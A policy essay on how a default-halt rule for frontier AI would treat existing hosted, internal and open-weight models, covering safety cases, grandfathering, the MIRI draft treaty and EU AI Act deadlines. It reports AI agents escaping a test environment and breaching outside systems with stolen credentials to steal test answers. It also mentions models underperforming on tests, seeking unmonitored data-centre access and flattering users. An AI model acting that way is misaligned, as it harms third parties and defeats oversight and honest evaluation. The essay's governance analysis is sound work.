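# How a Default Halt on Frontier AI Would Treat Deployed and Open-Weight Models

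## What a default-halt rule requires, and which models already exist

A proposed default-halt rule would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer would have to stop a covered activity unless the regulator had accepted the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Regulators already treat new medicines and nuclear plants in roughly this way, by making developers wait for approval.

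By the time a default-halt rule took effect, capable models would already be in use by customers and inside the companies that built them, and circulating as files that anyone can copy. Whether the rule should or could cover these models depends on what the developer has to show and which activity stops until the developer has shown it. Short statements of the idea tend to omit both details.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

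A safety case begins with a claim specific enough to be proved false. For example, a developer might claim that offering a model to the public with certain safeguards switched on keeps catastrophic risk below an agreed level. A regulator could borrow its definition of catastrophic risk from Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

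The developer then gives reasons for believing the claim. It might have test results showing that the model cannot help with, say, a biological weapon. If the model can help, the developer must argue instead that filters and monitoring stop people from getting that help, citing reports by experts who tried to get past them, and that nobody will steal the model and run it without the filters. A good case also lists the assumptions behind these arguments. For instance, test results count for little if the model performed below its actual ability.

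An accepted case clears a model only for "a stated use in a stated setting," so a new use or setting needs a new case. For example, a case for a model on the developer's own servers can rely on filters that the developer controls, but if the model is released as a downloadable file, whoever runs it can remove them.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under most US proposals, the developer can go ahead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft under which a company could release a model unless the government judged it unsafe and blocked it, a decision the company could challenge in court. The draft's negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators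 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would move some of the burden onto the company, but only once the secretary asked. A default-halt rule puts the whole burden on the company, and the activity stays stopped if the company makes no safety case or a weak one.

This also separates a default halt from a pause triggered by a warning sign. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for the second kind, would have frontier developers test their models and pause if the tests found dangerous capabilities. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A pause of roughly this kind took place in July 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum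 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

In that instance the warning sign was the harm itself. A trigger works well when signs of danger appear early and testers recognise them. If the tests miss a danger, a triggered pause never starts, whereas a default halt requires the developer to explain in advance why its tests would catch it. However, a default halt also stops safe work that nobody yet knows how to prove safe. If no developer can write an acceptable case, the rule is effectively a ban. Its design still differs from the flat cap on the size of training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft international agreement, because a developer with a good enough argument can proceed.

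The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, already said that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". It added that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. A safety-case requirement turns that principle into a procedure in which the developer writes down the justification and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

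### How models are built and reached

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. It starts with pre-training, a long run over huge amounts of text and other data that gives the model its general abilities. Regulators and researchers usually measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of individual calculations. Post-training is any later training of the same model, for example to make it follow instructions, write better code or refuse dangerous requests.

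Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a ban on training does not by itself stop anyone from running existing models. But much the same chips can do both training and inference, so a rule can dictate how a company divides its computing power between the two.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a licensed partner controls, and the operator can cut off access at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and others download them and run the model on their own machines. Some models are available only inside the company that trained them.

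An imaginary developer makes the differences easier to follow. On the cut-off date, the date that separates existing models from new ones, it has four:

- **Model A** is a hosted model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Customers use it every day.
- **Model B** has finished training, but only the developer's own staff use it.
- **Training run C** is half finished. Developers save copies of the weights as a run proceeds, so C already exists as a working, if incomplete, model.
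- **Model D** is an open-weight model of 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of A's training compute. People all over the world have downloaded it.

The models' sizes matter legally because the FRONTIER Act counts any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer", according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Model A is at that threshold, and Model D is far below it. Model B also has a real counterpart. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that one of the OpenAI systems behind the July break-ins was a research prototype the company had never meant to release.

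### Four meanings of "permission to continue"

A rule that a developer may not "continue" without an accepted case can be read in at least four ways. The developer might need one to keep training a model, to use it internally, to release it, or to keep serving it to existing customers. The table shows what must stop under each reading when there is no accepted case, and what then happens to the four models.

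| Permission to… | What stops | Model A (hosted) | Model B (internal) | Run C (half trained) | Model D (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue training | All training runs, including further training of finished models | Customers keep access; no further training | Staff keep using it; no further training | Stops halfway | Copies keep running; the developer trains it no further |
| use internally | The developer's own use of its models | Customers keep access; staff lose it | Sits idle | May go on, but staff may not put saved versions to work | The developer stops using it; outsiders do not |
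| release | Offering a model to outsiders for the first time | No change | Stays inside the company | May finish, then stays inside | No change |
| keep serving | Answering customers' requests on controlled servers | Goes offline | No change, since it has no customers | No change | Hosted copies go offline; downloaded copies keep running |

A serious rule would probably combine these readings. Each one alone protects against something quite different. The training reading halts C's training and leaves every model that already works in use. The release reading is the mildest for existing models. It does nothing to A and D, which are already released, and it lets developers keep training or using B and C internally indefinitely.

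The July incident shows the harm that last gap can allow. According to Nolan's account, two OpenAI models, one newly released and the other more capable but unreleased, broke out of an internal test environment. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to breach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A rule requiring permission to release a model would not have covered the unreleased system, because OpenAI was not trying to release it. In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent the Senate a letter asking for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally" (ARI 2026).

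Only the serving reading affects A's customers, so it is the most disruptive of the four and the one a government will find hardest to adopt. No reading does much about D, because every reading in the table applies to the developer, and the people running downloaded copies need nothing further from the developer and have no reason to ask anyone's permission.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk adds a fifth possibility, storage, by listing "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately. Even if B sits idle, a thief could copy its weights or an employee could switch it back on. OpenAI said that after the July incident it had deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Those steps address most of the storage risk without deleting the model.

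### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The break-ins also prompted the most prominent recent request for a way to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi counted 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that reprints the full text, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

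The letter warns that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It notes that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, and does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause".

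So the letter is evidence that many insiders want the option of a halt, and weak evidence that they would support a default one. Zvi goes further than the letter and comes close to a default halt. If an individual lab cannot meet safety and transparency requirements, he would require it to pause frontier training and other capabilities work until it can.

### A stopgap pause

A week after the letter, on 5 August 2026, the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out four concrete options, meant to follow one another as the government gains competence. The group presents them as tentative, saying that it spent "the better part of a week" on them and that none is as polished as its earlier work. Two of the options directly concern existing models.

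The simplest version of a default halt is a temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use their computing power only for inference for outside customers and to leave any other chips idle. Companies can keep earning money from their existing models but cannot train new ones.

For the imaginary developer, this pause would stop C but leave A's customers unaffected, and A could even serve more of them using the freed training chips. Staff could not use B, because their use is not external. However, the compute requirement alone would not prevent the developer from selling access to B, which finished training before the pause. A pause aimed at capabilities could therefore lead the developer to release an internal model, unless a separate rule on release prevented this. Copies of D run on other people's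 machines, so the calculation does not include them.

The group names two weaknesses in its own proposal. Companies might generate large amounts of training data and save it until the pause ends, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. A company could also get around the rule by having an outside customer use its model to produce training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors inside the companies would check that the claimed inference really is for customers. A 100% requirement also leaves no computing power for safety research. The group would like to make room for some but sees no easy way to distinguish it from capabilities work.

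This halt ends when the government has measures ready that let training resume, regardless of any safety case a developer makes for its own models. The intermediate options loosen the halt. One reserves part of a company's computing power for customers and part for safety research that the company must publish (for example, 70% and 25%). Another lets companies use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago.

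### A ceiling on risk

If a government could carry it out well, the group would prefer a design that brings back the safety case. The government appoints several third-party risk assessors and gives each of them employee-level access to every frontier company. The assessors each estimate the risk that a company's operations will create over a specific future period. A weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, must stay below a legal maximum. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

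That number comes from an illustration. The group assumes that there are three frontier companies, and that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that the new regime could cut that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group concludes that the average is roughly 1% per company per month.

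The arithmetic holds if the 40% falls within the same 18 months. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through them all is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a total risk of 42%. But a regime that slows companies down would lengthen the dangerous period, so the same total would have to cover more months. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a monthly ceiling of just under 0.6% per company. The group also adjusts the ceiling upward because early months probably carry less risk than late ones, so the maximum for any single month could be above the average.

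The group acknowledges that a 1% monthly risk is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% gives an hourly risk about 14,000 times as high, and the failure here is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, possibly its extinction. The group still thinks companies might struggle to stay under 1%. They might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre. They might also need internal arrangements that convince an assessor they would follow those plans. The burden of proof falls largely on the company, because an assessor who remains unconvinced will give a higher risk estimate.

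This design is useful for existing models because the assessors judge a company's ongoing operations, so it needs no cut-off date. Staff use of B and customer use of A both add to the company's total, regardless of when the models were trained. A company over the ceiling could lower its total by withdrawing a model, guarding it better or training more slowly. Copies of D on strangers' computers are again the exception, because running them is not part of the company's operations.

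The main objection is that the scheme depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies will press assessors for low risk estimates. A government could also use the process to punish a company it disliked, and such bias is harder to prove than a breach of a compute limit. Another problem is that very few assessors exist. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on information that companies volunteered, but the report contains none of the numerical risk estimates that the scheme requires. The supply of auditors may grow soon, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

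### Mandatory vetting before release

Other proposals apply the default halt only to release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that an independent evaluation should determine whether each new frontier model is safe to release to the American public. A model that failed would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get cleared models first, and any decision to block or release a model would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

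The evaluator might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department. Sexton considers its $15 million budget far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year. The government could instead license private auditors, but the labs would pay them, so they might approve models too readily. Either way, speed is a problem, because developers release frontier models every few months and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide.

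Sexton says the goal is not to slow AI development, and the design is consistent with that. The developer could finish C and use B internally however it liked, and neither model would need a pass until the developer wanted to release it. Model A is already past that check. The memo does call for safety evaluations to continue after release, which gives a regulator some reason to re-examine A, but its main check comes before launch.

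### The law in December 2026

No US jurisdiction has a default-halt rule in force as of early December 2026. None is known elsewhere, though this is less certain. The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on public-facing AI services both place duties on developers, but neither is known to require an accepted safety case before frontier training can proceed.

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as based on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while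 public bodies check their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Under such a law, a company can fully disclose a risk and still proceed.

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the planned federal review of models before release as voluntary, but noted doubts about how voluntary it would be. Those doubts had a basis, since in June 2026 the administration restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Its effects on those companies resembled those of a default halt, but the government chose its targets one at a time and had no published standard for developers to meet.

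Congress is considering stronger measures. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues compared three bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a default halt, since it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three has passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so any model a developer finished in the meantime would already exist when they applied.

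## Exempting existing models from the rule

Lawmakers often exempt whatever existed before a new rule from some or all of its requirements, which is known as grandfathering. Under a default-halt rule, this would let developers keep using or offering existing models without an accepted safety case. Several proposals and one major law already grandfather older models, though they differ in how long the exemption lasts and what a developer must do to keep it.

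### Forms of exemption

Under a permanent exemption, the imaginary developer could serve Model A, its hosted model, for as long as it liked without writing a safety case. Lawmakers could instead exempt Model A until the developer changes it substantially, but that would give the developer a reason to avoid substantial changes, even ones that would make the model safer.

A grace period would exempt A until a fixed date, say two years after the rule began, by which time the developer would have to get a safety case accepted or take A offline. Lawmakers can also limit an exemption to models the developer has registered with the regulator. Registration takes little effort, and it would show regulators how many unreleased models like B exist. Lawmakers could easily combine the two conditions, for example by giving a developer three months to register A and two years to get its safety case accepted.

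Any of these exemptions also needs a test for which models count as existing. B, which only staff use, would be exempt if a model only had to finish training before the cut-off date, but not if it had to be on the market by then.

### The argument for an exemption

One reason to exempt existing models is that they have a record. Many people have used A for months, so its developer knows much more about its faults than about those of a model nobody has used. B, however, has no record with customers. A's record is good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. If a model has been in use for a year without a catastrophe, and its monthly risk is constant, that record alone is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 22% a month. Ruling out a risk above 1% a month, the average ceiling per company in the AI Futures Project's example, would take about 25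 years without a catastrophe. Test results and near misses are more informative than the absence of disaster, but a developer that has them can put them in a safety case instead of relying on an exemption.

People also made plans under the old rules. A hospital may have built A into its records system, and the developer paid to train A when no law required permission. Withdrawing A overnight would penalise both for acting lawfully. But customers can switch to another model if they have time, and developers already retire hosted models by choice. Reliance on the old rules therefore justifies a grace period about as long as switching takes, though it does not seem to justify a permanent exemption.

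Removing a model can also be difficult or impossible. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, wanted the government to license frontier AI. One of its staff, giving a personal view, promised that the group's proposal would exempt existing open-source models because trying to put them "back in the box" was intractable. The aim was to stop new releases from advancing the open-source frontier. This argument is strong for Model D, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't apply to Models A or B, which the developer can switch off.

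The last premise is that an exemption would make the rule easier to pass. Users and developers would oppose a rule that immediately took away popular products, and it might never pass. An exemption reduces that opposition and may even win support from companies with strong existing models, which would gain from a rule that stopped rivals from training new ones. Those companies would then have a strong reason to fight any later attempt to end the exemption. If lawmakers want it to be temporary, they should put the end date in the original law, while they still have bargaining power.

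Together, these premises most strongly support exempting D, because there is almost no alternative. They also support a temporary exemption for A. They give almost no support for exempting B, because it has no customers and the developer could leave it switched off.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal that leaves existing models in use comes from MIRI, the institute behind the cap on training runs mentioned in the previous section. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers expect that the halt might need to last for decades.

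The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so breaking the ban with hardware small enough to escape monitoring would be hard. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise the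 limits would gradually lose their effect, because the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year.

The agreement would not require anyone to stop using existing models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that this includes models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 of these in mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30. Model A, at 10^26 FLOP, is 100 times over the limit and Model D is five times over it, but both could stay in use, as could Model B. The agreement would only cap their further training, at 10^23 FLOP.

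Scher and colleagues give several reasons for exempting existing models. Many older models have openly available weights, so preventing their use isn't feasible, but preventing large modifications to them is. The group also wanted to keep the benefits of current AI and make the halt easier to accept. A country that joined could keep running its chips under supervision, which gives it a reason to join.

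A ban on training new models is also much easier to verify than a ban on dangerous uses of existing ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that would let a data centre answer customers' questions but not train a new model. To check that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous, inspectors would have to know what it is being asked to do.

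### Whether MIRI's condition still holds

The exemption depends on existing models being safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. They reason that a model of the second kind could find more efficient training methods, which would weaken the limits on hardware. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance superintelligence.

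MIRI was already cautious about exempting existing models. It described frontier models as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense" but possibly close to some of the capabilities that worried it. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also pointed to OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expected the agreement to come into effect in one to two years.

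The damage from OpenAI's July 2026 break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe, but it came from inference alone, so a ban on training new models would not have stopped it.

The evidence on automating AI research is more direct. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in October, its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks are still far from replacing a research team. But the concern behind the agreement was models that speed up the search for better training methods, and a model can do that even if it needs human help.

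So the condition is now doubtful for the most capable models but still reasonable for most older ones. By MIRI's reasoning, a government that adopted the agreement today would need some control over how companies use their best existing models, especially for AI research. It is uncertain how well that would work. Scher and colleagues note that companies already monitor inference for attempts to make biological weapons, but they don't know how comprehensive this monitoring is or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), published in July, still warns that advances in capability could make the plan less effective.

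### Equal danger, unequal treatment

The basic objection to exempting existing models is that a model's completion date has no bearing on how dangerous it is. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, one finishing the day before the cut-off and the other the day after. The earlier model stays in use while the later one needs a safety case, even though a terrorist could do the same damage with either.

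Some lawmakers have proposed treating old and new models alike. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. Developers that refused could not deploy their systems, and those that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill has no cut-off date or exemption for existing systems. It defines deployment to include providing access to a system, which seems to cover systems that customers already use.

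Equal treatment places a fairly light burden on developers under that bill because they only have to take part in the tests and hand over material on request, and they don't have to pass. A default-halt rule would require much more, and no regulator could review every existing model before the rule took effect. Applying it to all of them at once would take safe models offline along with dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to treat existing models the same as new ones from the start, but it doesn't explain why a model should still be exempt once the regulator has had time to review it.

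A better way to reduce the burden is to exempt models that pose little danger. The Center for AI Policy planned a fast track for models that fell within its broad legal definition but clearly weren't dangerous. It later planned a lower tier in which developers would have to report to the government but wouldn't need a licence. An old model could use the same route as a new one. Its developer would have to make a small safety case showing why it belonged there.

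### The rush before the cut-off

Announcing a cut-off date in advance could make AI development faster and more careless for a while, because developers would have a reason to rush to qualify for the exemption. The imaginary developer could rush to finish run C, or declare a half-trained model finished. If the exemption required a model to be on the market, the developer could release B after less testing than planned.

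With 18 months' notice, the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would apply, developers could train many models the size of Model A or one that is far larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days under realistic but optimistic assumptions. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP, the size of Model A, in about 12 days. Runs on that scale are less efficient in practice, and developers need months to prepare them, but 18 months is long enough to allow for both.

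Developers would presumably rush harder to release models before a cut-off if the exemption were worth more to them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the European Union's cut-off for older general-purpose models. Launching a week earlier would have given the company up to two more years to meet the EU's requirements for that model, but it either could not launch earlier or did not think the extra time was worth the effort. This is weak evidence about a default halt, because a developer that missed a halt's cut-off might lose the use of its model altogether.

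Lawmakers can reduce the rush by choosing a date that has already passed when developers hear of it. Under the US Clean Air Act, standards for new power plants applied to plants on which construction began after the regulator proposed the standards in August 1971, even though they became final only that December. A default-halt bill could use the date of its own introduction. Developers could keep working while the bill was pending, which answers their objection that they cannot stop work for every bill when most never pass. They would only have to accept that a model finished after that date might need a safety case later.

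Another remedy is to exempt only models that customers had been using for some time, perhaps six months, before the cut-off. Developers would then gain nothing by rushing out a release just before the cut-off, and every exempt model would have at least some record in use.

### Protection for incumbents

Companies that already have powerful models would benefit most from an exemption. Under the MIRI agreement, a company could keep selling access to an existing model trained with 10^26 FLOP, while a newcomer could not train one above 10^24 FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the newcomer would need just over four years to match a 10^26 FLOP model trained with today's methods. But the agreement restricts research to stop such improvement, so the newcomer might never catch up.

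Part of this advantage comes from the halt itself. Any rule that stops new training freezes the ranking of companies, and the exemption determines whether the leaders can keep earning money from their position. Withdrawing every strong model would remove the advantage but seriously harm customers. A time-limited exemption is a compromise, since an incumbent would need an accepted safety case to keep its lead after the deadline. A regulator could also charge for the exemption and spend the money on reviews, which would return some of the advantage to the public.

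### Old chemicals and old power plants

Two American laws show what can happen when an exemption has no deadline. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. It exempted chemicals already in commerce if companies reported them for an official inventory. About 62,000 chemicals were on the inventory when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979.

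The EPA could still act against an old chemical, but it had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 old chemicals and had restricted only five. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The agency's reviews of new chemicals had led to action to reduce risk for roughly 3,500 of the 32,000 that companies had submitted, or about 11%. Those actions include companies withdrawing their chemicals, so the two records are not strictly comparable. But that difference alone cannot explain a gap of 11% against less than 0.01%, and old chemicals were not obviously safer.

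The burden of proof explains much of the gap. For an old chemical, the agency had to gather the evidence and survive a lawsuit, while the manufacturer could wait. A default-halt rule would have the same problem if the regulator had to prove existing models dangerous before acting on them. Congress ordered a systematic review of existing chemicals in 2016, 40 years after the original law. When the agency then asked companies which chemicals were still in use, fewer than half of the 86,000 on the inventory turned out to be active. The inventory had grown for decades without showing which chemicals were still on the market, so a register of AI models would need regular updates.

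The backlog would be much smaller for AI. A regulator with 62,000 chemicals has to choose a few to review, but it could in principle review all of perhaps a hundred large models. But AI models are harder to review in one way, because new tools or better instructions can get an unchanged model to do things that its original testers never saw, whereas a chemical's properties stay the same.

Power plants show how an exemption can keep old products in use. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new plants but exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. Many lawmakers expected the old plants to close soon. But the standards made new plants more expensive, which gave owners more reason to keep old ones running.

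Four decades later, in 2010, generating units that had started operating in or before 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in the United States and 75% of the sulphur dioxide, according to the GAO. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units for the same amount of electricity. Not all of that is due to the exemption, because some old plants would have survived anyway. In a 1993 analysis of 44 utilities, the economists Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but had not caused a statistically significant increase in emissions. The exemption clearly let old plants go on polluting more than new ones, but it is less certain how much extra pollution it caused by delaying their retirement.

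Exempting existing AI models mostly avoids the problem with exempting old power plants, which is that they stay in use when their replacements would be cleaner. A new AI model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, and a halt aims to delay more capable models. If the rule leads people to use an existing model for five years when they would otherwise have switched to a stronger model after a year, it is working as intended. The power-plant problem arises only where newer models are safer at the same level of capability, for instance because they refuse dangerous requests more reliably. An exemption that ends when the model changes would discourage developers from making such improvements.

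A model's weights never wear out, so an exemption for a model wouldn't expire by itself the way an exemption for a plant eventually does, even if the plant lasts half a century. Developers normally retire a model because they have a better one, and a halt would stop them from developing better ones. An exemption without a deadline could therefore last as long as the halt does.

### Deadlines in the EU AI Act

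The European Union's AI Act gives existing general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the large models behind chatbots, extra time to comply. Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. Newer models get no such period. The Act's requirements for general-purpose models are much lighter than an accepted safety case, but a default halt could likewise set a later deadline for existing models.

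The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the article in July 2026. It kept the deadline for general-purpose models but changed the treatment of high-risk systems (AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or as a safety component of a product) and of systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

| What was on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do | Change in 2026 |
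|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly; systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 | Cut-off was 2 August 2026 |
| Systems that generate content | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 | New provision |

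Under the EU's test in the first row, the imaginary developer's models A and D would have until 2027 to comply if they had been on the market before August 2025. B would get no extra time if the developer released it now, however long ago it finished training. The test therefore gives no advantage to models that companies have not released.

Under the grace period, the European Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain an older model if retraining is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. This matters for rules about training data, since a company may not have kept full records of what it used years ago. The provider must disclose and justify any such gap. A default-halt regulator could similarly accept a safety case with missing records for an old model, but only if other evidence filled the gap. If the missing information was essential to showing that the model was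 safe, excusing its absence would amount to a permanent exemption.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of older models still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The second row of the table shows how postponing a rule can widen an exemption as a side effect. High-risk systems are exempt if they were on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, so when lawmakers postponed those rules, they also moved the cut-off, by 16 months for some systems and two years for others. A high-risk hiring tool launched in early 2027 will now be exempt until the company significantly changes its design, whereas under the old wording it would have had to comply. A default-halt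 bill should set its cut-off as a fixed calendar date, so that delaying the rule doesn't exempt more models.

The postponement happened largely because the regulators weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would be unlikely to welcome a default halt. But strict rules also have a problem if their deadlines move whenever the regulator is late.

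A default halt would be especially prone to this problem because few people can assess a frontier safety case. If hundreds of pages of evidence arrived shortly before the deadline, the regulator might have to choose between taking useful models offline before reading the evidence and extending the exemption for everyone. The law could avoid that choice by applying the deadline only to the developer's submission. A developer that submitted nothing would have to stop serving its model, while one that submitted a complete safety case on time could continue until the regulator decided, unless the regulator found an urgent danger.

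## When an upgraded model counts as a new model

An exemption covers a model as it stood on the cut-off date, but developers usually keep updating their models. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year since its launch, all under the same name. An update that April made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the change within days. The imaginary developer could upgrade Model A, its hosted model, in the same way for years. Eventually, customers would be using a much more capable model that had never needed a safety case.

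A law that exempts existing models therefore needs an identity test, a rule for deciding when a changed model stops being the exempt one. The test has to let developers fix faults without losing the exemption, but not let them build new frontier models under old names. The model's name can't serve as the test because the developer chooses it. A regulator could detect any change to A's weights by keeping a digital fingerprint of them, but the fingerprint would differ just as much after a tiny correction as after months of training.

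### How a finished model gains ability

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained weights plus an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those weights. A system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Laws often leave this boundary unclear. The researchers reviewed academic papers and policy documents and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model.

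Several kinds of upgrade change a model's weights through training, so a rule about training can cover them all. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In distillation, the developer trains the model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can also expand a model by adding new weights and training the larger model.

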